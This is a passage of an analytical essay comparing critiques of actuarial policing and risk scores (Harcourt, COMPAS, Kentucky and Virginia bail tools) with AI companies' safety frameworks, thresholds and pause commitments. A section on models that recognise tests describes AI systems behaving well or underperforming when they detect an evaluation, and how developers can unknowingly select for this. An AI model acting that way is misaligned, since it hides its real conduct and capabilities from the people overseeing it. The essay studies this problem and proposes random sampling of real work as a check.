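Economists measure responsiveness as an elasticity, here the percentage change in offences when stops change by 1 percent. In the middle row, the elasticity is 0.4 for both groups, and the shift prevents two offences. In the bottom row, it is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A's offences fall by 10 percent, B's rise by 10 percent, and the total goes up by two. The police would still catch slightly more offenders per 100 stops, about 6.6 instead of 6, so they could report the policy as a success.

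Harcourt wrote, in a passage that the sociologist Peter Moskos quotes, that profiling a less responsive group will "probably increase the overall amount of crime". The example suggests a stricter condition. Because A offends at twice B's rate, crime rises only if A is less than half as responsive as B, at least for a small shift away from equal policing.

A targeted group might respond less than other groups. Gross (2008), in *History, Race, and Prediction*, explains that black and Latino drivers who carry drugs may have fewer legal ways to earn a living, so they continue despite the extra searches, while white drivers notice that police seldom stop them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi adds that the majority's larger numbers make an overall increase in offending easier to produce, and that the effect doesn't depend on anyone planning or coordinating a response.

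It is unclear whether this happens on real roads. The book concedes that data on police searches don't measure how much each group offends or how strongly it responds. Barnes adds that people within a group are unlikely to respond alike. Moskos finds the argument more intriguing in theory than in practice, and thinks the book is weakest where it relies on economists' assumptions about rational criminals.

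There is better evidence that people adapt to security measures in general. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, reports that hijackings fell sharply after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but that bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose proportionally more. Even so, he concluded that nobody knew whether profiling young Muslim men would prevent terrorist attacks or lead to more of them. Similarly, his argument about responsiveness shows that the economists had not proved profiling efficient, but proving that profiling raises crime would take measurements that nobody has.

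### Arrests that seem to confirm the targeting

Harcourt illustrated the second argument, which is about records, in a 2003 article. He imagined a city with two million men aged 15 to 40, a quarter of them from a minority group. He assumed that 4.95 percent of minority men offended, against 2.02 percent of the others, so minority men made up 45 percent of all offenders. Police in his example stopped 150,000 men a year and gave the minority 45 percent of the stops, to match its share of offenders.

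That counts the difference between the groups twice, although it sounds proportionate. At those rates, 67,500 stops of minority men send 3,341 of them to jail, and 82,500 stops of other men send 1,664. The minority's share of new prisoners is therefore 67 percent, compared with 45 percent if stops had ignored group membership. If police then use the 67 percent to allocate the next year's stops, the share rises to 82 percent, and by the fifth year it is 94 percent.

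Harcourt also assumed that each extra man in jail meant one fewer offender on the street. Under that assumption, minority men were offending slightly less than the others by the end of the fifth year (2.46 percent against 2.52 percent), but arrest records made them look more dangerous than ever, an effect he called a ratchet.

Barnes replies that the ratchet works only if police never ask whether their data are biased. Officers who divided arrests by stops would see the gap between the groups closing, since by the fifth year 2.9 percent of minority stops and 2.4 percent of other stops led to jail. But real officials sometimes reason as Harcourt supposed. New York's police commissioner defended his force's stops by saying that their ethnic breakdown closely matched that of people committing crimes. The state attorney general found that in 1998 and early 1999 the police made 9.5 stops per arrest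 for African Americans and 7.9 for white people. That supports the first step of the argument, though it doesn't show a police force updating its targets from its own arrests year after year.

The two arguments also can't both apply at full strength to the same offence, because the first depends on people responding to policing and the ratchet depends on crime barely responding to it.

Gross, drawing on Feeley and Simon, also questions Harcourt's assumption that supporters of profiling want less crime. Harcourt tries to show them that they are mistaken about how to reduce it, but if some of them mainly want to manage a population they regard as troublesome, proof that crime has not fallen may not persuade them.

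### Why a company might not declare a threshold crossed

An AI company can respond to its own framework by changing what it concludes about a model as well as what it does, whereas drivers can respond to police only by changing what they do. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place. Concluding that a model was far enough below the threshold therefore saved the company a great deal of work.

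At the highest thresholds it would have saved much more. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that people generally took the old policy to require protection against government-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

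Under Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, declaring that a model had reached a capability threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

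His account is valuable because he was there and it does not flatter his employer. He had also been pushing for the new policy for about a year, and the pressure was one of his main arguments for it. His belief that the company's judgements stayed reasonable is harder to assess, since people under pressure are badly placed to notice its effects.

A framework with harsher consequences for crossing a threshold can lead companies to declare fewer crossings, because the more a declaration costs, the more tempting it is to stay silent. Suppose a declaration would cost a company $2 billion in delays. If it says nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders will prove it wrong, which would cost it $1 billion in lost business. Silence then costs $200 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. If the required safeguards cost only $50 million, the same company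 would declare.

Anthropic's record is consistent with this. In May 2025 it adopted its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Those protections were demanding, but the company could build them. It had not faced the same choice at a threshold that implied a pause, so this one episode can't establish that its decision depended on how demanding the required response was.

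The May decision also shows why incentives can have so much influence on an assessment. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky says a company is in a "grey zone" when it cannot show that a risk is low but also cannot convince others that it is high, and expects companies to spend a long time there. Reasonable people in that zone can reach either conclusion. The company's interests can affect the result without anyone lying if staff examine alarming test results even slightly more sceptically than reassuring ones.

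Exceptions can create the same incentive. Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause that let the company relax its safeguards if competitors weren't taking similar precautions. Williams and Freund note that a company relying on such a clause has a reason to argue that its models add little to the risk, even when they add a lot.

### Models that recognise tests

A driver who spots a police car slows down until it has gone. An AI model may similarly behave well in a test because some detail of the task reveals that it is a test. Anthropic concedes in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

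A model that recognises a test of its conduct might avoid an action it would take in real use. It might also underperform on a test of ability, so that its developer places it below a threshold it has crossed. Google considered this second possibility when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon.

When models behave better in tests they recognise, the resulting error makes them look too safe, whereas ordinary measurement error can also make models look too dangerous. A developer may also select for this error by accident. Suppose one version of a model misbehaves in 4 percent of real tasks of a certain kind and recognises a fifth of the tests, while another misbehaves in 5 percent and recognises four-fifths. If both behave perfectly in the tests they recognise and as usual in the rest, the first fails 3.2 percent of tests and the second only 1 percent. A developer that keeps the version with fewer failures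 will therefore keep the second, even though it misbehaves more often in real tasks.

If the developer repeated this choice over several rounds of training, the test results could keep improving while real conduct did not. Like Harcourt's police, the developer would be relying on a record distorted by its own earlier decisions, though it would come to overlook a danger rather than exaggerate one. The model would not need a plan, just as the drivers in Shalizi's account did not need to coordinate, because the developer's selection would be enough to separate test results from real conduct.

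Assessment is less likely to distort penal risk scores than AI test results, because penal scores depend partly on facts that prisoners can't change. A federal prisoner can lower his PATTERN score by completing courses, whether or not they change him, but he can't change his age. Training can alter most of what an AI developer tests, so a developer has less reason than a prison to assume that a measure that worked on last year's cases still measures the same thing.

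### Where the comparison breaks down

Harcourt's result about total crime depends on two populations competing for a fixed amount of police attention. AI companies mostly don't compete for testing in this way. When Anthropic tests more thoroughly whether its models help with weapons, it takes no testers away from OpenAI and gives OpenAI no new reason to be careless. Someone blocked by one company's filters may try another company's model, much as attackers turned to other methods after airports installed metal detectors, but this doesn't imply that testing increases total risk.

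Harcourt's mechanism is easier to recognise inside a single company, because staff time is limited. Under the old policy, Anthropic put much of its security effort into preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company may have underinvested in the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. He also wonders whether making a model very hard to misuse on a few topics is better than making it somewhat hard to misuse on many. These are one senior employee's doubts, unsupported by measurements, but they match the structure of Harcourt's argument, since the company moved protection towards the danger it had predicted and may have left other areas weaker.

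A more important difference is that the company being assessed often runs the assessment. If police let drivers search their own cars and report what they found, reported drug finds would fall close to zero, but this wouldn't show that the policy had deterred smuggling. AI companies have better reasons than smugglers to report honestly, including their reputations and their staff's principles. But they choose the tests, interpret the results and set the thresholds. Harcourt's critics could reasonably question whether drivers respond to policing strongly enough to matter. There is less room for that doubt with AI companies, because a company can change its model's classification without changing the model.

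### Possible remedies

Outside testing makes a wrong classification more likely to be discovered. In the example above, raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 90 percent would raise the average cost of silence from $200 million to $900 million. That is still less than the $2 billion cost of declaring, so outside testing might not be enough to prompt a declaration while the consequences of declaring remain so severe.

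Independent review is hard to arrange. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic is effectively "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to remove from its public reports. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to review all its work. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help to create them by committing to use them.

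Anthropic's remedy was to separate disclosure from penalties, so a bad finding in a Risk Report no longer commits the company to a pause. Karnofsky expects this to make it easier for the company to be honest. He adds that having to publish can discipline a company even without a penalty. When staff considered weakening the weapons filters, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public update.

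Anthropic's later disclosures about the contractors' unfiltered chats and its higher rating of the risk from misalignment fit his prediction. Neither admission required Anthropic to stop anything, though, and nobody can know whether it would have made them under the old policy.

The separation also has a drawback. Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a report disclosing such a risk would attract less attention than a pause. They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. If they are right, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to, but the same change would be a worse trade for a company that would have kept its promise.

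Alternatively, an outside body could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the framework would then determine which safeguards the company needed. The company would still have a reason to dispute the evaluators' decision, because it would bear the consequences, but it could no longer settle the dispute by itself. It would also have to give the evaluators enough access to find evidence it might prefer to avoid.

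None of this solves the problem of models that recognise tests, since a model may recognise an outsider's test too. Barnes makes a more useful proposal. Harcourt wanted police to give up prediction and choose people at random. Barnes considers that impractical, and suggests that highway police profile drivers on some days and choose whom to stop with a weighted coin on others. Data from the random days would show how often each group really offends, and comparing them with data from the profiling days would show how drivers respond to profiling.

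An AI developer could likewise supplement its tests by reviewing a random sample of its models' ordinary work, where the models have no test to recognise. If a model misbehaved in one real task in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 tasks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Reviewers would still have to recognise the misbehaviour, and a sample of that size would almost certainly miss misbehaviour that occurred only once in ten million tasks.

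## Who decides how much risk is acceptable and which harms count

Reviewers can estimate how often a model misbehaves by sampling its ordinary work, but someone still has to judge how much misbehaviour to accept. Critics of actuarial justice complain that officials make such judgements while appearing only to calculate. The best-known example is a dispute about COMPAS in which both sides' calculations were correct.

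### The COMPAS dispute

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) investigated COMPAS for the news organisation ProPublica. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and used public records to find out who had reoffended within two years. In the table, a medium or high score counts as a prediction that someone will reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
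|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Had a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Had a low score, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely to have a medium or high score as white defendants who did. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong comparison. It argued that judges see a defendant's score without knowing what he will do, so a given score should mean the same thing for every defendant. By that standard COMPAS did fairly well, as the last row shows.

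The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why a tool can't satisfy both sides. Four quantities describe how it performs for a group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the tool fails to flag.
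- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who don't reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

Any three of them fix the fourth:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40 percent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). In group A 50 percent of people reoffend, and in group B 40 percent do.

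| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those who reoffend) | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 200 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 27% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who don't reoffend are one and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, purely because the groups' base rates of reoffending differ.

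A court could insist on a false positive rate of 27 percent for both groups, but then the PPV or the false negative rate in group A would have to change. If the court kept the PPV at 0.6, the false negative rate in group A would rise to 60 percent, and it would miss 300 people who went on to reoffend instead of 200. If it kept the false negative rate at 40 percent, the PPV in group A would have to rise to about 0.69. That would require better information about group A, and flagged people in group A would then be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in the other group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never makes a mistake.

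Northpointe's standard keeps the meaning of a score the same across groups, while ProPublica's protects people who would not have reoffended from being wrongly labeled high risk. Statisticians can measure the drawbacks of each standard, but they can't calculate which is fairer. The base rates are also open to dispute, since records of reoffending depend partly on where police look. The critics are right to object when someone calls a tool "accurate" or "unbiased" as if there were no choice left to make between standards.

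### What a cut-off decides

Any cut-off for classifying AI models also involves a choice between errors. Fairness between groups has little bearing on that choice, because nobody owes two models equal error rates.

Let *F* be the harm done by a false positive and *M* the harm done by a false negative. If the chance that a case is dangerous is *p*, acting against it does expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it alone does expected harm of *pM*. Acting is better whenever *p* is above

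*F* / (*F* + *M*).

A court that detains everyone with more than a 60 percent chance of reoffending treats a needless detention as one and a half times as bad as a mistaken release. Someone who thinks a needless detention is ten times as bad should detain only people whose chance of reoffending is above about 91 percent. If an AI company thinks releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is a thousand times worse than adding unnecessary ones, it should add safeguards once the chance that the model is dangerous passes about 0.1 percent.

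Two executives could therefore agree that there is a 2 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold and still disagree about what to do. AI companies seldom state the probability at which they would act, but they imply one when they describe the evidence they need. When OpenAI acted because it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, it was using a low cut-off. A company that waited for proof of the same ability would be using a high one. The difference between these standards of evidence mainly reflects how much worse each company considers a missed danger than a false alarm.

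OpenAI wants its tests to have both "high precision and high recall", meaning a high PPV and a low false negative rate. A better test can improve both, but with a company's existing tests, flagging more models usually raises recall and lowers precision, so staff have to decide which matters more.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Even a company that knew the exact risk would have to decide whether to accept it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, but also speeds up medical research enough to save 500 lives a year. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so someone who only compares expected deaths with lives saved would release it. Someone who thinks no company should run more than a one in a million chance of a disaster that size would refuse. A third person might object that nobody had asked the people who could be killed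 whether they accepted the risk.

Anthropic wants its models' benefits to outweigh their risks "from the perspective of the world at large", a standard that seems closest to adding up lives. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer apply that standard on the world's behalf, and the company earns money if they decide that the benefits are greater.

The two executives face some checks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. A third party reviews the company's compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the executives had received the right documents and published their reasons, but would not have to consider whether they had accepted too much risk.

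At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee accepts any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision.

The charge that moral choices are disguised as technical ones applies less to Anthropic than to sellers of risk scores. Anthropic calls its decision a weighing of risks and benefits, and has to give its reasons in public. It also thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The charge fits OpenAI better, because its vague requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk sounds like an engineering specification.

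Both companies still face an objection about their authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Their executives could reply that somebody has to decide and that they know the models best. That knowledge is a good reason to trust their estimates of the risk, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk strangers should bear, especially when their companies profit from the release.

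### Which harms count

Someone has to choose which harms to consider before anyone can weigh them. RAND's researchers concentrated on robbery and burglary, so their scale could not identify any other kind of high-rate offender. OpenAI has published five criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and a danger must meet all of them. It says that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. The exclusions in the last column are inferences from the criteria, not OpenAI's own list.

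| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Dangers nobody has thought of |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Gradual shifts in political power |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A hiring tool that unfairly rejects some applicants |
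| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce on the same scale, at the same cost or for the same people | Familiar kinds of discrimination |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could repair | Job losses spread over a decade |

When OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, it said the risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It now deals with persuasion by setting rules for how its models behave, banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Persuasion does not obviously fail the severity criterion, since manipulation that helped start a war could kill thousands.

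OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier in the same update, and explained that decision more fully. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. These reasons are sensible, but while the shortage of fissile material makes a disaster less likely, secrecy only makes the danger harder for OpenAI to measure. OpenAI still researches the risks from these weapons in the lower tier.

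Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and guessed that Anthropic might have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Version 3.4 gives no reason either. But Anthropic promises that each Risk Report will state its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so those reports could explain the removal.

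The companies also set different thresholds for severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes the deaths of thousands of people. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers those whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19, which killed millions. An attack that killed 20,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition but fall far below Anthropic's higher threshold. Neither company could use a laboratory test to establish that its threshold was wrong.

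Some critics object to putting catastrophe first. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made this objection in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, a reply to an open letter that called for a pause in developing powerful AI. They wanted attention to go to harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, synthetic media that reproduces systems of oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. No company had published a safety framework at the time, but the frameworks have the same priorities as the open letter. Kaminski's observation that lawmakers neglect harms that are hard to quantify also applies to OpenAI, which made measurability a condition for including a harm in its framework.

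The choice of criteria affects whether large wage losses count. If AI cost 5 million people $40,000 a year each in wages, the total would be $200 billion a year, enough to reach OpenAI's figure for severe harm if lost wages count as damage. The last criterion would probably still exclude these losses, because they would build up slowly and governments could retrain or compensate the workers. Under this test, a harm counts as remediable if feasible remedies exist, even if no one pays for them.

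Anthropic's policy partly covers concentrated power. Its research threshold is meant to identify AI that could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. For models past that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to stop even their chief executives from bypassing internal rules on use. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. OpenAI discusses concentrated power outside its framework. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that commercial competition helps prevent concentration of power. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI to rural electrification, whose benefits reached people unevenly at first.

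Both companies respond to the broader criticism by saying that a safety framework is only one of their policies. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on social effects cover other concerns, and that it wants the framework to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size.

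The reply is partly persuasive. A capability threshold suits a danger that appears when a model becomes able to do something new, but a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. The harm from discrimination depends largely on who uses the model and for what. A framework that covered every harm might also have no requirement definite enough to enforce.

But moving a harm to another policy can change what the company has to do about it. If OpenAI finds that a model has reached a "High" level of hacking ability, its framework forbids release until safeguards are in place. The framework has no such rule for a model's power to persuade. The reply would be more convincing if the other policies also required the company to test models before release and publish the results, and named someone who could stop a launch.

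Law has already changed one of these choices. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI now has procedures for a danger close to persuasion, which it removed from its own framework a year earlier. It could evidently have kept persuasion on the list, and someone else could have written a different list.

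### A shared limit on capability

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had suggested basing the limits on a measure called perplexity. A week later, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, took up the idea and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit.

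Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. (In practice the units are often parts of words.) If it gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, it is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words, so its perplexity is 4. A better model scores lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which ranks models in the same order.

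Perplexity is attractive because a company can calculate it without asking anyone whether help is "significant". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quoted a METR employee who doubted that it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to counting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

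The number still leaves the main decision open. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one did not. They wrote that society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment with the same title as their post, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, since a limit that changes over time can still bind a company while it is in force. But the plan can't bind companies until someone sets the limit.

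Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss alone because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability.

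| Models compared | Loss | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. If danger increases with overall ability, GPT-4.5 would be the false positive and o3 the false negative.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it any weaker. Even honest companies might respond to the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

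Kaplan works for a competitor, and a limit on loss would affect companies differently depending on how they train their models. But his objections are mostly factual, and other companies could test them by comparing their own models' loss with what those models can do. Testing could not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, who agreed about the numbers but disagreed about what fairness required.

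Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. With four measures, the companies would also need a rule for combining them. Stopping a model when it crosses any one limit would hold back more harmless models than stopping it only when it crosses all four, but it would also let fewer dangerous models continue.

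## Whether risk scores and thresholds bind the people who apply them

A limit on risk has an effect only if the people who are supposed to apply it do so. Feeley and Simon's critique largely assumes that they do, because a score that a judge ignores can't replace the judge's own view of what a defendant deserves. The parole agents Lynch studied resisted the classifications their managers gave them. Judges have much more freedom than parole agents, and researchers have measured how judges in two American states used that freedom. AI companies have even more, since they can rewrite a rule as well as depart from it.

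### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges were expected to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but could override this by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions before and after the change. She found that judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) reprints her summary.

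The Intercept (2020) reports that in the months after assessments became compulsory, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. More than half of that gain was gone by early 2016. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also saw judges overriding the tool.

Release without bail can rise much more than total release, because many of the defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid it. Suppose that before the law took effect, 70 of every 100 defendants were released, 30 without bail and 40 by paying it. Afterwards, 43 are released without bail and 31 by paying. Release without bail has risen by 13 points, but total release by only four. The other nine defendants benefit by keeping their money, but they would have been released anyway. The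 extra releases in Kentucky also meant that more defendants missed court or committed offences before trial.

A comparison over time can't rule out every other cause. The initial jump came so soon after the law that little else could explain it. Stevenson attributes the decline to judges "going back to their prior ways", but it took years, so other changes may have contributed.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for sentencing. One tool identified the lowest-risk people convicted of drug and property offences, whom judges could then keep out of prison. Another identified sex offenders who might receive longer sentences. Judges were free to disregard both. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores.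 But they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In the working-paper version, they added that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

The Virginia judges systematically departed from the scores by being lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less, so being 19 raises a defendant's predicted danger but lowers his culpability. Following the scores would have meant sending more young people to prison because of their age, which normally counts in their favour. Feeley and Simon expected the language of probability to replace the language of blame, but the Virginia judges used their discretion to bring blame back in. In doing so, they may have given up some of the crime reduction that the tool was meant to deliver.

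Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky and Virginia and stressed that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them. In both states the tool had the most influence when it was new, and judges then returned to their own priorities. Kentucky's judges went back to requiring money bail from people the tool rated as fairly low risk, while Virginia's judges were more lenient than the tool recommended with people it rated as high risk. Two states are enough to rule out the idea that discretion always makes decisions more lenient or always makes them harsher.

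### Anthropic's promise to pause

Unlike Kentucky's judges, who departed from a rule that stayed in force, Anthropic changed its rule. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

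People still argue about how firm the promise was. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky maintained that all his earlier writing on such commitments had presented them as a route to government policy and generally mentioned escape clauses. Under an earlier definition quoted there, developers would delay a model "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The definition left open whether a developer would do this even if others carried on, and many readers naturally took it at face value.

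The 24 February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix and mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning models past the automated research threshold.

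| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
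| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't require Anthropic to delay at all if a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous. The first two also depend on good evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits it will often lack that evidence. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases too, but the current text says only that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which lets it decide against a pause without breaking any promise.

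Anthropic gave several reasons for the change besides its argument that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. It said that in the two and a half years before it announced the new policy, the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain test results made a weak public case, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. RAND's fifth level of security, meant to protect against the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" according to the RAND report that defined it. Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the later safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but it said it rejected that option because doing so would have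 undermined the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky argues more generally that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that not every policy change should be hard. A company that binds itself tightly years in advance may have to spend effort on measures that no longer help, and he thinks this danger is especially serious in such a fast-moving field. He accepts that vaguer rules make it easier for people to talk themselves into what suits them.

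Critics answer that Anthropic had already benefited from the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accuses the company of abandoning commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and asks how much it gained from people who had acted on them. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment, for example, can't get back the years since. Mowshowitz also reads flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, which makes its exact wording less informative about what the company will do.

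Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens, and the ropes were useful only if they held when he asked to be released. Anthropic can fairly reply that it should not bind itself if it may have to change course for a reason nobody foresaw. But the main reason it gave was competition, and it could foresee in 2023 that it would have competitors.

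Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. Their doubt supports the rewrite, but it is also a reason to trust company promises less in general. If well-informed readers discounted the pause commitment while it was in force, the commitment already bound the company less than its wording suggested.

### OpenAI's response to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a threshold it had defined but not prepared for. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

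The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI instead paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. These controls included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring all autonomous use of Astra, including during training.

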